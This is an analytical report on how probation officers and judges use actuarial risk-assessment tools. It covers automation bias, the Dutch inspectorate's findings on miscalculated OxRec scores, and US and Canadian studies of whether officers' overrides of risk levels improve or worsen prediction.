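Judges have taken part in larger real-world tests. Virginia gave its judges risk scores to consider when sentencing people for certain felonies. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences than they otherwise would have, and those with low scores received shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

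This was partly because judges treated young defendants leniently. The tool rated young people as high-risk because they reoffend more, but courts have long regarded youth as a reason to punish less. A judge who gave a short sentence to a 19-year-old with a high score may have fully accepted the forecast and still thought the sentence was right.

The Virginia results should be applied to probation with caution, because judges and probation officers use scores in different circumstances. A judge choosing a punishment has to consider blame, whereas an officer's risk level is supposed to describe only risk. The judge receives a score someone else has produced and may see the defendant for an hour. The probation officer has usually answered the assessment questions personally, may have learned how to get the score they want, and can revise the rating over months of appointments. An officer who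 disagrees may also need a manager's approval to override the score. Any of these differences could make officers follow a score more or less closely than judges do.

Judges don't all respond to risk tools in the same way. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) deals with judges who resisted a risk tool in Pennsylvania, while psychologists in the Catalan focus groups feared that judges would discard their reports in favour of RisCanvi's result. Portela and colleagues point out that studies of real courts can't easily separate a tool's effects from those of other changes that happen while it is coming into use.

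### How to test for automation bias

Officers in a test need enough information to see that a score is wrong. Suppose researchers use the case of Daan, the man on probation for burglary, whose correct score is 37 per cent. They prepare a second printout with a score of 63 per cent and a previous violent offence, although his file clearly shows that he has never committed one. They randomly divide probation officers into three groups. All get the same file, but one group sees no score, one sees 37 per cent and one sees 63 per cent.

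The officers' reliance on each score can then be calculated as the share of the distance that they moved towards it:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{average with score} - \text{average without score}}{\text{score} - \text{average without score}}$$

If the officers without a score put Daan's risk at 45 per cent on average, and those who saw a score of 37 per cent put it at 41, the second group moved 4 of a possible 8 points towards the score, so their reliance is 0.5. If those who saw 63 per cent put it at 54, they moved 9 of 18 points, which is also 0.5. The officers would then have relied on the wrong score of 63 per cent as much as on the right one, and the contradiction in the file would have made no difference. If those who saw 63 per cent had instead put it at 46, they would almost certainly have noticed the error.

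The contradiction in the file is essential, because without it an officer could reasonably trust a tool that is normally reliable. In *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, a paper on the ethics of tools that include OASys, Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) suggest another situation that researchers could use, in which a score is calculated correctly but leaves out something important, such as a gang targeting the person. They worry that practitioners may feel unable to depart from the score even then. They also worry that an officer may adjust a score because of a fact it already includes. A good experiment would include both kinds of case, so that an officer could not do well by always following the tool or always departing from it.

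To separate automation bias from anchoring, the researchers could add a group of officers who are shown the 63 per cent but told that it belongs to a different person. These officers would have no reason to rely on the score. If their estimates still rose, the number would be acting as an anchor, and telling officers to check scores more carefully might not help much.

Several other details could spoil the result:

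- **How often the scores are wrong:** officers who meet an absurd score in every third case will soon start checking all of them. Errors should be about as rare as they are at work, which means that the experiment needs many officers or many cases.
- **When officers give their own view:** asking for it first makes it possible to measure how each person moves. It may also make people defend their first answer or, as in Catalonia, put less effort into it. Some officers should therefore see the score from the start, as most do in practice.
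- **What the researchers measure:** an officer might keep the same risk level but stop looking for evidence once the score has appeared. If officers have to request each document, the researchers can see whether a low score makes them less likely to ask for the police log.
- **Who takes part:** the Catalan crowd workers and professionals differed in both their accuracy and how often they changed their minds, so members of the public are a poor substitute for officers.

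Researchers should use invented cases, since a false score in a real one could send somebody to prison or leave a victim unprotected. But nothing happens to an officer who gets an invented case wrong, and fear of blame may be one of the main reasons officers follow a score. One possible way round this is to use sets of models like those Singh and Castillo studied, which are about equally accurate but sometimes give different predictions for the same person. A service could randomly choose which model's score an officer sees. Neither score would be deliberately wrong, and any difference in how officers treated similar people would be due to the score. However, the models agreed about most people, so the experiment would need a very large caseload.

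Neither of the two main experiments gave serving probation officers a deliberately wrong score. Oleson and colleagues tested only whether serving officers could calculate the right score. Portela and colleagues showed people wrong predictions, but the professionals in their study worked in the Catalan justice system and had no files that could have helped them spot the mistakes. Outside these experiments, Dutch probation officers who had the files worked for years with a tool that gave them wrong scores about real people.

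## The Dutch OxRec tool and how officers weighed its faulty scores

On 12 February 2026, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which reported that the probation service's software had never calculated an OxRec score correctly. Officers had relied on that software since 2018 when writing advice for prosecutors and judges. This was not a planned experiment and had no control group, but officers could in principle have noticed from a person's file that the score didn't fit.

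### From the file to the final judgement

A case often begins when a prosecutor asks for advice about a suspect. Three organisations do this work: Reclassering Nederland, a probation service for people with addictions, and a branch of the Salvation Army. The officer reads the criminal record, interviews the suspect and people close to them, and works through RISc, the main Dutch assessment. OxRec comes at the end:

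1. The officer answers its 13 questions. This is compulsory for every person, so the officer cannot skip it in a case where it seems unsuitable.
2. The software shows the chance of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, within one year and within two, with a risk category for each.
3. It then immediately asks the officer for a final judgement.
4. It copies the percentages and categories into the report, which goes to the suspect, the prosecutor and the judge.

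The officer can adopt OxRec's category or choose a different one and give reasons. The service tells officers to compare their own estimate with the tool's, which they can do only if they have already formed one. The inspectors saw a risk of anchoring, because officers give their final judgement right after seeing the tool's result. If the software had first asked officers to enter their own category, the service would have a record of how often they changed their minds.

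The software doesn't show how it weights each factor, so an officer who sees a score of 52 per cent cannot tell whether drugs, age or an earlier violent offence contributed most. By July 2025, OxRec estimates had also appeared in 97 published court judgments, and Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments.

### What the software got wrong

The inspectors used the source code, its version history and the design documents to trace three errors back to 2018. The most serious was that the software swapped the prison and probation formulas. This made scores too high for people who had not been in custody and too low for people who had been in custody for six months or more.

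The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in custody as if they had never been in custody. This error alone would have given them the wrong formula, but because of the swap they got the right one. The third error was that the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571 for general reoffending, which lowered the scores of people who misuse drugs.

Daan, the invented man on probation for burglary, should have scored 37 per cent. The swap raises this to 47 per cent, and the lower drug weight reduces it to about 45. The percentage is wrong, but he stays in the medium category. If a man leaving prison after a year should have scored 52 per cent, however, the software would show a little over 40 and rate him medium instead of high.

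The scores were also inaccurate because the Dutch version leaves out migration background and severe mental illness and fills in the same value for everyone. The inspectors accept that a service may have good reasons to drop a question, but they object to replacing the answer with a constant. Researchers can do this when they test a model on a whole population, but it leads to errors in an individual's score.

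The usual solution is to re-estimate all the weights without the missing question, because the weights depend on each other. If people with psychosis are more often unemployed, for example, the new weight for unemployment would capture some of the risk linked to psychosis. The service could have re-estimated the weights before it introduced OxRec, or later with the data it had collected since 2018.

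### How many people had the wrong risk category

The inspectors estimated the effect of all these faults with a simulation. They calculated the risk for every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did it.

| Result | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
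| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The errors for violence were smaller because the prison and probation formulas for violent reoffending are more alike.

The figures of 21 and 6 per cent are shares of the possible combinations of answers for which OxRec gave the wrong category, but the press and ministers answering parliament soon presented them as shares of actual cases. The simulation counted each combination once, however rare it was. A married woman with a high income who had spent two years in prison counted as much as an unmarried, unemployed man with a short sentence, although probation officers meet far more people like him.

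Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, thought the inspectors had overstated the problem. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he pointed out that the errors came from the local software, which the developers did not help build. His team simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 per cent, presumably meaning one percentage point. He also argued that leaving out severe mental illness would have little effect, since no more than 3 per cent of people in comparable samples have it.

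The two simulations probably weighted people differently. Severe mental illness is a yes-or-no question, so about half of the inspectors' combinations must have included it, compared with Fazel's 3 per cent. If the software were wrong by eight points for people with such an illness and by one point for everyone else, the average error would be 4.5 points in a group where half are ill, but 1.2 points in a group where 3 per cent are. Fazel does not explain in his statement how he chose his 100,000 people, but if they resembled a real caseload, his average would be lower for this reason alone.

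The finding that OxRec mostly underestimated risk may also depend on how the simulation weighted the combinations of answers. Three of the four possible answers about time in custody are six months or longer, and the swap lowers the scores of people with those answers. In the simulation, 75 per cent of the combinations came out too low. In a caseload with many suspects who had never been in custody, overestimates would be more common and might outnumber underestimates.

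Even so, weighting can hardly explain the whole gap between the inspectors and Fazel. The swap alone moves Daan's score by ten points, and he is a fairly typical person on probation. An average error of one point for general reoffending is hard to get unless most people had spent only a short time in custody, for whom the swap did no harm.

Fazel may have averaged the errors differently or for a different outcome. In the inspectors' figures for general reoffending, the average size of an error is about five points, but the net error is about two if overestimates and underestimates cancel out. For violence, the average size is about 0.9 points, close to Fazel's figure. NL Times does not report which outcome he meant or whether he let errors cancel out.

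A small average error can also include large errors for some people. Three per cent of the roughly 43,500 assessments a year is about 1,300, and each of those scores would have ignored a serious illness. The service could find out how many people had been in the wrong category by running the correct formula on its stored answers.

### What 78 per cent agreement can mean

In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases. Some of these matches would have occurred even if officers and the tool had chosen their categories independently. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

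$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. To calculate chance agreement, one needs to know how often each side uses each category. The inspectors did not publish those shares, so the ones here are invented. Suppose OxRec puts 40 per cent of people in the low category, 45 per cent in medium and 15 per cent in high, while officers put 35, 45 and 20 per cent there. The calculation is:

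1. Both choose low by chance in 0.40 × 0.35 = 14 per cent of cases.
2. Both choose medium in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25 per cent, and both choose high in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3 per cent.
3. Chance agreement is therefore 37.25 per cent.
4. Kappa is (0.78 − 0.3725) / (1 − 0.3725), or about 0.65.

If both instead put 80 per cent of people in the low category, 15 per cent in medium and 5 per cent in high, chance agreement rises to 66.5 per cent and kappa falls to 0.34. The same 78 per cent could therefore mean fairly close or rather weak agreement.

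We cannot tell from kappa who influenced whom or what officers did with the wrong scores. If the simulation's figures held for the real caseload, about 212 in every 1,000 people had the wrong category for general reoffending. Officers who accepted right and wrong scores equally often, 78 per cent of the time, would have accepted about 165 of those 212. But officers who rejected every wrong category and accepted nearly every right one would also have agreed with OxRec 78 per cent of the time. That seems very unlikely, but the agreement figure doesn't rule it out.

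Officers agreed slightly more often, in 82 per cent of cases, with the tools they used for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences (STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007). The inspectors found no errors in the software for those tools. Officers can see how many points each answer adds, and they train for about six months to assess these men. Officers who know a tool well can agree with it often, so high agreement alone does not show that they have stopped using their own judgement.

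### The VU analysis, the interviews and the coin toss

In 2021, Chantal van den Berg and colleagues at VU Amsterdam compared how much the OxRec score and the areas of life that RISc covers contributed to officers' final judgements. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the OxRec score and the person's offending history had the most influence on the judgement of general risk. The VU team concluded that OxRec was not decisive. However, it was the strongest factor in judging the risk of violent reoffending.

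"Influence" here means a statistical association. If a man has an earlier violent offence, OxRec gives him a higher score and the officer is likely to be more worried about him, whether or not the officer looks at the score. An analysis can separate the effect of the score from the effect of the offence only if it accounts for everything the officer and the tool considered. An officer's impression that someone was lying in the interview is unlikely to be in the data.

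Researchers could use the software errors to get round this problem. They could calculate each person's correct score and include it in the analysis alongside the score the officer saw. The correct score would account for what the answers should have predicted. If the displayed score still helped to explain the officer's judgement, that would be evidence that seeing it had affected the judgement. The researchers would need to compare people with similar time in custody, because the size and direction of the error depend on it.

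The inspectors also interviewed five officers and heard that OxRec counted as much as the officer's own estimate, meant less thinking and explaining, and sometimes settled doubtful cases. But some officers said they still had to justify their estimate in full and could depart from the tool. Five officers are too few to represent three organisations, but the remark about less thinking is notable because an officer has little reason to volunteer it to an inspector.

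The training may have encouraged this. In a podcast, the service's own academy told officers to use both OxRec and their own judgement, but added that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. If that were true, combining the two could only make the forecast worse. The research comparing tools with unaided judgement found only that tools did better on average. Dutch officers weren't working unaided either, because they had just assessed nine areas of the person's life in RISc.

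The podcast also discusses an officer who thinks someone is a medium risk when OxRec puts them in the low band. It suggests checking whether the percentage is one or two points from the medium band and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. Considering the distance from a cut-off is reasonable, but in the inspectors' simulation the general reoffending score was wrong by about five points on average, so a gap of one or two points meant very little.

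The inspectors saw a heightened risk of automation bias in this training. That is a fair judgement about the conditions in which officers worked, but the inspectors did not measure how often officers accepted a wrong score when the evidence in the file contradicted it.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

An officer had little chance of spotting these errors, so the seven years they lasted do not show that officers had stopped thinking about the scores. For Daan, 45 per cent looks as plausible as 37, and nothing in his file could reveal which was correct. The clearest clue was that people with long stays in custody scored too low compared with people who had never been in custody. Someone would have had to compare many cases to see this.

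Officers could also disagree with a score without suspecting a fault. They departed from OxRec in 22 per cent of cases, or about 9,500 times a year. An officer who raised a prisoner's category probably thought the tool had left out something about the prisoner, not that it had used the wrong formula. If officers often corrected scores upwards for prisoners and downwards for people on probation, that pattern should be in the service's records, and a routine check of departures might have found it.

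The service doesn't seem to have run such checks. Arjen Schmidt of the Inspectorate told the broadcaster NOS that nobody was checking the systems and that the organisations lacked the expertise to use them responsibly. *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*, on waarmaarraar.nl, reproduces the interview. No single person or group was responsible for the algorithms, and the inspectors found too few software tests to catch the errors. One worked example would have been enough, because the formula was public and a tester could have calculated Daan's score by hand and compared it with the one on the screen.

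The developers had validated OxRec on Dutch records before the launch, but they tested the published formula, not the code the service later wrote. Reviews of officers' work couldn't find the fault either, because an inspector can find a report thorough and well argued without knowing that one of its percentages is wrong. For *Op maat adviseren*, an earlier Inspectorate report on the quality of probation advice, inspectors read 58 files and spoke to 151 probation staff. They judged the advice generally good and confirmed that officers used RISc.

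The long delay is therefore much stronger evidence that the software was poorly managed than that officers deferred to it. It does show that officers' judgement did not protect against this kind of error, and a service cannot rely on people to catch a fault of a few points that they cannot see.

### The service's defence

In the Dutch justice ministry's response to the inspectors, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), State Secretary Rutte passed on the probation service's main defence, that the algorithms are not decisive and do not replace professional judgement. According to the service, they act as a "mirror" that officers can use to check a view they have already reached. Rutte added that the tools could make advice more consistent and help prevent errors in reasoning.

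The service also saw OxRec as a form of feedback about similar people, because officers often never find out whether the people they assess reoffend. This could be valuable if the scores were correct, but because the formulas were swapped, an officer who mostly assessed people outside custody would have kept receiving estimates that were too high. Over several years, those estimates could have raised the officer's idea of a normal level of risk, even in cases where they rejected the score.

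Jessica Westerik of Reclassering Nederland could not rule out that the system had led to people being released too early or sentenced for too long, but she thought this very unlikely, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). In ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*, a spokeswoman for the Council for the Judiciary, which represents the Dutch courts, said that judges weigh all the facts and that probation advice is only one of them. Victim Support Netherlands replied that any wrong estimate could have concrete effects, such as earlier leave or lighter supervision.

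Each later decision-maker makes it less likely that a wrong score changes a sentence, but this protection is weaker if the judge reads the same wrong percentage in the officer's report. In Coenradie and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the member of parliament Coenradie asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received a heavier punishment because of an algorithm. Van Bruggen, Rutte's successor, answered no. That answer is not very reassuring, because the government says nobody can find out whether this has happened.

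The ministry argues that advice always comes from a human judgement, which no one can reconstruct afterwards. An officer who wrote a report in 2021 can't reliably say what they would have written with a different score, but researchers could look for the scores' influence across large groups in at least two ways. First, they could compare judgements before and after the service corrected the swap in autumn 2025, which lowered the scores of people outside custody almost immediately. If officers' final judgements for similar people fell at the same time, the scores had been influencing them. Second, they could compare judgements before and after February 2026, when the service stopped using OxRec. They would have to allow for other changes, including the extra checks by colleagues that replaced the tool.

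### The dispute over neighbourhood and income

Correcting the code does not resolve an older complaint about OxRec. In 2020, van Dijck warned that its neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, since some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The probation service replied that OxRec does not ask about ethnicity. The minister at the time argued that the score distinguished people by social and economic status, not by origin. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* points out that neither explained why the score could not still be a proxy for ethnicity.

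The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, considers neighbourhood and income likely proxies for race or nationality. Its framework allows a service to use them in risk profiling only if they substantially improve the tool, there is no reasonable alternative, the use is proportionate, and the service keeps monitoring quality. The inspectors found that probation had not met these conditions and concluded that its current use of neighbourhood and income was prohibited.

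In a reply to van Dijck that Fazel co-wrote, the service described the effect of the neighbourhood score as minimal, changing the predicted risk by 0 to 2 points on average. If so, the score does little harm to most people, though it could still move someone from 29 to 30 per cent and into the medium category. But it also adds little accuracy, so it is hard to argue that OxRec needs it. The effect of removing income is unknown.

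Van Bruggen has not promised to remove either variable. He told Coenradie that ignoring factors linked to reoffending might make estimates less realistic, and that the service would drop a variable only if it led to unjustified distinctions. But a link with reoffending is not enough to justify using a variable. Income may be linked to reoffending mainly because people without jobs have less money, and OxRec already asks about employment. The relevant test is how much accuracy the tool loses when researchers remove income and re-estimate the other weights.

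It is harder to find out whether OxRec gives people with a migration background higher scores for the same actual risk. Westerik told NOS that the service does not want to discriminate and doesn't record nationality or ethnicity. That protects people from one form of unequal treatment, but the service would have to link its records to data from elsewhere to check the scores for this bias.

### The pause and OxRec's status in 2026

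The inspectors warned the heads of the three organisations about OxRec in July 2025. The swap was repaired that autumn and the final report followed in December, but the service did not pause the tool until 12 February 2026, the day the report was published. In Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), another set of parliamentary questions and answers, Van Bruggen explained the delay by saying that the change looked small but affected many officers, and that the service needed time to agree new ways of working so that the quality of advice would not suffer.

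The service told the inspectors that stopping OxRec at short notice would have very harmful operational effects. That fits poorly with the claim that the tool was only a mirror, used to check a judgement officers had already made. The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because a tool can be part of a routine without deciding the result. But if officers already had a full judgement of their own, they should not have needed seven months to prepare to work without the check.

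During the pause, officers still estimate the risk of reoffending, using RISc and their professional judgement, and a colleague may review the result. The service kept using the tools for sexual offences. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a briefing note for the state secretary, states that the aim is to bring OxRec back once all the improvements are in place. The service must first verify all of the software and examine the neighbourhood and income questions.

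In August 2026, the Algorithm Register still listed OxRec as "in development". According to the entry, last changed in February, the service was repeating the Dutch validation. The government expected to report to parliament on progress in autumn 2026.

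## When officers override the score, and whether they are right to

Dutch officers departed from OxRec in about one case in five. To judge whether they were right, we would need to know whether the people they assessed reoffended. Researchers have been able to check this for overrides in the United States and Canada, where services record both the tool's risk level and the level the officer finally assigns. They can compare both levels with later arrests or convictions.

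### How an override works

In *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten describe the rules that United States federal officers followed in 2012 and 2013. An officer who thought PCRA had underestimated or overestimated someone's risk could ask for a different level of supervision.

The judiciary's written policy lists four groups for whom an officer may override the score: people classified as sex offenders, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with signs of severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. Overrides on these grounds are called policy overrides. Any other override is discretionary, and the officer must justify it fully in writing. A supervising officer must approve both kinds, and under the policy overrides should be relatively rare.

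The policy recommended that officers start people convicted of sexual offences at the highest level while investigating them, then move down anyone who turned out not to be dangerous. Seventy-seven per cent of people whose main conviction was for a sexual offence received an override. These overrides mostly reflect the policy rather than an officer's opinion of the individual.

In 45 per cent of the overrides they filed as discretionary, officers gave one of the policy grounds as the written reason. Cohen and colleagues moved these overrides into the policy group before analysing them.

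The Canadian LS/CMI also allows overrides. According to MHS's *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, the manual says assessors should use them in less than 10 per cent of cases. They should draw on unscored parts of the assessment, such as specific risk factors, prison experience and personal circumstances, which can justify either a lower or a higher risk level. The assessor has to record a rationale with logical arguments and reasonable evidence.

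### Meehl's broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review started the debate over clinical and statistical prediction, also gave the classic argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible who knew this would lower the forecast without needing a study of professors with broken legs.

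The argument depends on a broken leg being a certain fact, unlike an officer's feeling that someone is "slipping". It is also too rare for anyone to have built it into the formula, and nothing already in the formula stands in for it. Its effect is so large that the forecaster doesn't have to guess how far to adjust the forecast. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario*, give a probation equivalent, a person who has a high score but is physically incapacitated. If a burglar has a severe stroke, his long record still gives him a high score, but his officer has good reason to ignore it.

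Most of what officers learn about people is less clear-cut. Heavy drinking, for example, is common on any caseload, and many tools already count it. Meehl expected true "broken leg" cases to be rare. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that people who are free to depart from a formula tend to find too many exceptions. Researchers can use override records to test whether probation officers do the same.

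### How often officers override, and in which direction

The 2016 federal study covered 58,524 people. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covered 259,571 people and summarised the Canadian research. That research includes *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012), on Ontario, and *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018), on Quebec.

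| Service | People | Share with an override | Share of overrides that raised the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, 2012–13 | 58,524 | 9.4% | 98% |
| US federal, 2012–17 | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% |
| Ontario (Wormith and colleagues) | about 26,000 | 16.5% | 90% |
| Ontario (Orton and colleagues) | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% |
| Quebec (Guay and Parent) | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% |

The Ontario rates are well above the manual's 10 per cent, and sexual offences explain only part of the gap. Officers there overrode the risk level for 35 per cent of people convicted of sexual offences and 15 per cent of everyone else.

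Outside Quebec, nearly all overrides moved people up. In the federal low/moderate band, where people could move either way, officers changed the level of 2,006 people and moved only 62 of them down. Of the 3,356 people in the top band, who could only move down, six did. The moves were therefore mostly upwards not just because most people start near the bottom. In Quebec, officers made 144 moves down and 93 up, though 237 overrides are too few to establish what is normal in the province.

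Schaefer and Williamson's Australian survey cannot go in the table because they asked staff about their own habits and did not count overrides in case records. Their results suggest that departures from the tool depend partly on how exhausted the officer is. If so, some departures cannot be responses to unusual facts about the case.

Federal officers' written reasons for discretionary overrides seem even less likely to point to an exceptional fact that the score misses. In the 2020 study, the most common reason was substance abuse, at 25 per cent, followed by mental health problems at 14 per cent, and non-compliance and a violent history or tendency at 12 per cent each. More than half of the reasons concerned matters that PCRA already scores, including drug use, criminal record and work. An officer who moves someone to a higher risk level because of drug use, for example, may be counting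 the same fact twice.

These officers have some reason to override the score. PCRA uses whole points, so two people can get the same point for drugs even if one has a far worse problem. Cohen and colleagues found long descriptions of addiction and failure to seek treatment in the override records, and suggest that officers thought the tool gave such problems too little weight. The officer may be right about a particular person, but is adjusting a weight that researchers derived from many cases using an estimate based on far fewer.

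Officers also gave reasons for overrides that had nothing to do with risk. They cited electronic location monitoring and the collection of fines, both of which take up working time. An officer who raises someone's level to get credit for the extra work may agree with the score, so later arrests cannot show whether the override was right. They can show whether the final level still reflects the risk of reoffending.

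### When an override adds information

Suppose a tool puts 100 people in the low-risk band, and ten of them go on to reoffend. In the medium band, 30 per cent of people reoffend. An officer reads the 100 files and moves 20 people up to medium. Three of the possible results are:

| Result | Reoffend among the 20 moved up | Reoffend among the 80 left in place |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
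| B | 3 (15%) | 7 (9%) |
| C | 6 (30%) | 4 (5%) |

In result A, the officer chose whom to move no better than chance. The override made the medium band less informative, because the band now includes 20 people who reoffend at the low-band rate. In result C, the officer saw something that the tool missed and moved the 20 people to the band that matched their risk. Treated as a forecast for these 100 people, the officer's sorting has an AUC of 0.5 in result A and 0.72 in result C.

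In Result B, the officer was right that the 20 people were riskier than the others in the low band but wrong to call them medium-risk, because 15 per cent is much closer to 10 than to 30. Since officers can only move people by a whole band, an officer with sound instincts can still make the final levels worse.

Fourteen of the 20 people do not reoffend even in result C, so a single case cannot show that an officer was wrong to move someone up. The test must compare a large group of people with overrides to people from the same original band whose level stayed the same.

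### What happened to the people officers moved up

The 2016 study made this comparison, using arrests within a year:

| Level from the score | No override | Moved up one level | Moved up two | Moved up three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 12.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% | – | – |
| High | 32.0% | – | – | – |

This is very close to result A. Officers moved 1,272 people from the bottom level to the top, and the police arrested about 53 of them. If these people had been as risky as those whose scores put them in the top level, the police would have arrested about 407.

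Many of the moves to the highest risk level came from the policy on sexual offences. But of the 928 people moved up one level from low, about seven in ten had discretionary overrides, and their arrest rate was no higher than that of people left at low. The only sign that officers had noticed a risk the score missed was among people moved from low/moderate to moderate, whose arrest rate was 12.6 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for those left at low/moderate. Fewer than 800 people were moved in this way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

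Officers' judgement looks better in the few cases where they lowered the risk level. They moved 62 people from low/moderate to low, and 6.5 per cent of them were arrested, closer to the rate for the new level than for the old one. That is only four people, so the result may mean nothing. It would make sense, though, if officers lowered a level only when they were very sure.

### The 2020 study and its AUC figures

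The larger federal study took in all 94 judicial districts and people first assessed with PCRA between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers had changed the level of 27,480 of them. The outcome was a new arrest for any crime within two years, leaving out arrests for breaking the conditions of supervision. For the people with overrides, Cohen and colleagues compared how well the original and final levels ranked them:

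| Type of override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sexual offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Before the overrides, the bands separated these people well. The police arrested 7 per cent of those in the low band, 19 per cent in low/moderate and 28 per cent in moderate. After the overrides, 17,001 of the 27,480 were in the high band, and the arrest rate was 17 per cent in both the moderate and high bands.

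Much of the fall in AUC from 0.67 to 0.56 follows from the sexual offence policy, which put 93 per cent of the people it covered into a single band. A ranking that places nearly everyone level cannot have an AUC much above 0.5. The fall shows that the policy discarded the information in these people's PCRA scores, not that officers would have judged them badly one by one. The fall for discretionary overrides, from 0.67 to 0.63, is much smaller and is the fairer measure of officers' judgement.

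Even that figure compares people who received overrides only with each other. If officers had moved every one of them up exactly one level, their order would have stayed the same, and so would the AUC, whether the moves were right or wrong. An override is useful if it separates the people who get one from those who don't, so the test has to include both groups.

A rough calculation from the 2016 figures, covering all 58,524 people, gives an AUC of about 0.70 for the original risk levels and 0.67 for the final ones. Overrides also doubled the size of the high-risk group, from 3,356 to 6,686, and its arrest rate fell from 32 per cent to about 22. That was hardly higher than the moderate group's rate of 20 per cent. The overall loss of accuracy was modest because nine in ten people had no override.

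The 2020 study also paired 25,180 people who had overrides with people who had none but were similar in PCRA scores, age, sex, race and district. The odds of a new arrest were 57 per cent lower for those with overrides. This calculation compares people at the same final level, so someone whom an officer moved from low to high is compared with someone whose score was high to begin with. The result confirms that the new label overstated the risk, but it does not show that the person who was moved was safer than others with the same score.

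In Canada, too, studies have mostly found that overrides make predictions less accurate. In Ontario, Orton and colleagues found that the adjusted risk levels generally predicted worse than the unadjusted ones. Among the 237 people with overrides in Quebec, the AUC also fell, even though officers had lowered the risk level for most of them. A study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, which Cohen and colleagues also summarise, found a decrease too small to be statistically significant.

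### Whether officers were responding to possible harm

An officer might accept that a man is unlikely to be arrested again and still want to see him every week, because any new offence would be serious. A measure that counts arrests for any crime gives a stolen bicycle and a rape equal weight. On this view, officers did poorly in the studies at a prediction they were not trying to make.

The 2016 study offers a partial check, because it also counted arrests for violence, including assault, robbery, sexual assault and homicide. Among low-risk people without an override, 0.6 per cent were arrested for violence within a year, compared with between 0.5 and 0.6 per cent of those whom officers moved up. In the two middle bands, the people moved up were also arrested for violence at about the same rate as those left in place.

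That counts against the idea that officers had spotted the dangerous people, but doesn't disprove it. The low-risk figure rests on about 14 arrests among 2,558 people. It also puts a punch in a bar in the same category as a murder, and one year is a short time to observe rare crimes. Many victims of sexual offences never go to the police, so the records are least complete for the group that received the most overrides.

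Some of the Ontario evidence weakly favours the officers. *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory-Ontario* (2014), the thesis behind the article by Orton and colleagues, reports results separately for different kinds of reoffending. For people convicted of violent or sexual offences, the original risk levels were significantly better at predicting general, violent and non-violent reoffending. The final levels, after overrides, were slightly better at predicting sexual reoffending, but the difference was not statistically significant. Officers may have known something about the risk of sexual reoffending that a general tool missed.

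A single level cannot express both how likely someone is to reoffend and how serious the offence might be. If an officer raises a man from low to high because he might do something terrible, a colleague who reads "high" will think he is likely to reoffend. England and Wales avoid this confusion by recording the risk of serious harm separately. The federal service added an assessment of violence to PCRA's supervision levels in 2017, which is why the 2020 study covers only the period up to that change. The service has also changed its policy on people convicted of sexual offences, after research found that PCRA could predict their general and violent reoffending, and that the police arrested many of them less often than other people on supervision. Officers now have to finish a thorough background investigation before they assign the level.

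### Whether closer supervision changed the result

Another defence of overrides is that the people whom officers moved up may really have been riskier, but the extra attention stopped them from reoffending. Their lack of reoffending would then make the overrides look mistaken, even though they had worked.

Officers did more for low-risk people whose level was raised by an override. In the 2016 study, they averaged 1.1 contacts a month for each low-risk person without an override, counting conversations with family, employers and others as well as with the person. For low-risk people moved to the top level, the average was 3.1, close to the 3.3 for people who scored high. Treatment differed even more. Ten per cent of low-risk people without an override received treatment that the probation office paid for, compared with 55 per cent of those with one and 81 per cent of those moved up under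 the sexual offence policy.

In the 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues reject the idea that supervision explains their results, because the overall arrest rate was 15 per cent under both the original and the final levels. That argument fails because both figures are based on the same arrests of the same people, so they would be identical whatever effect supervision had.

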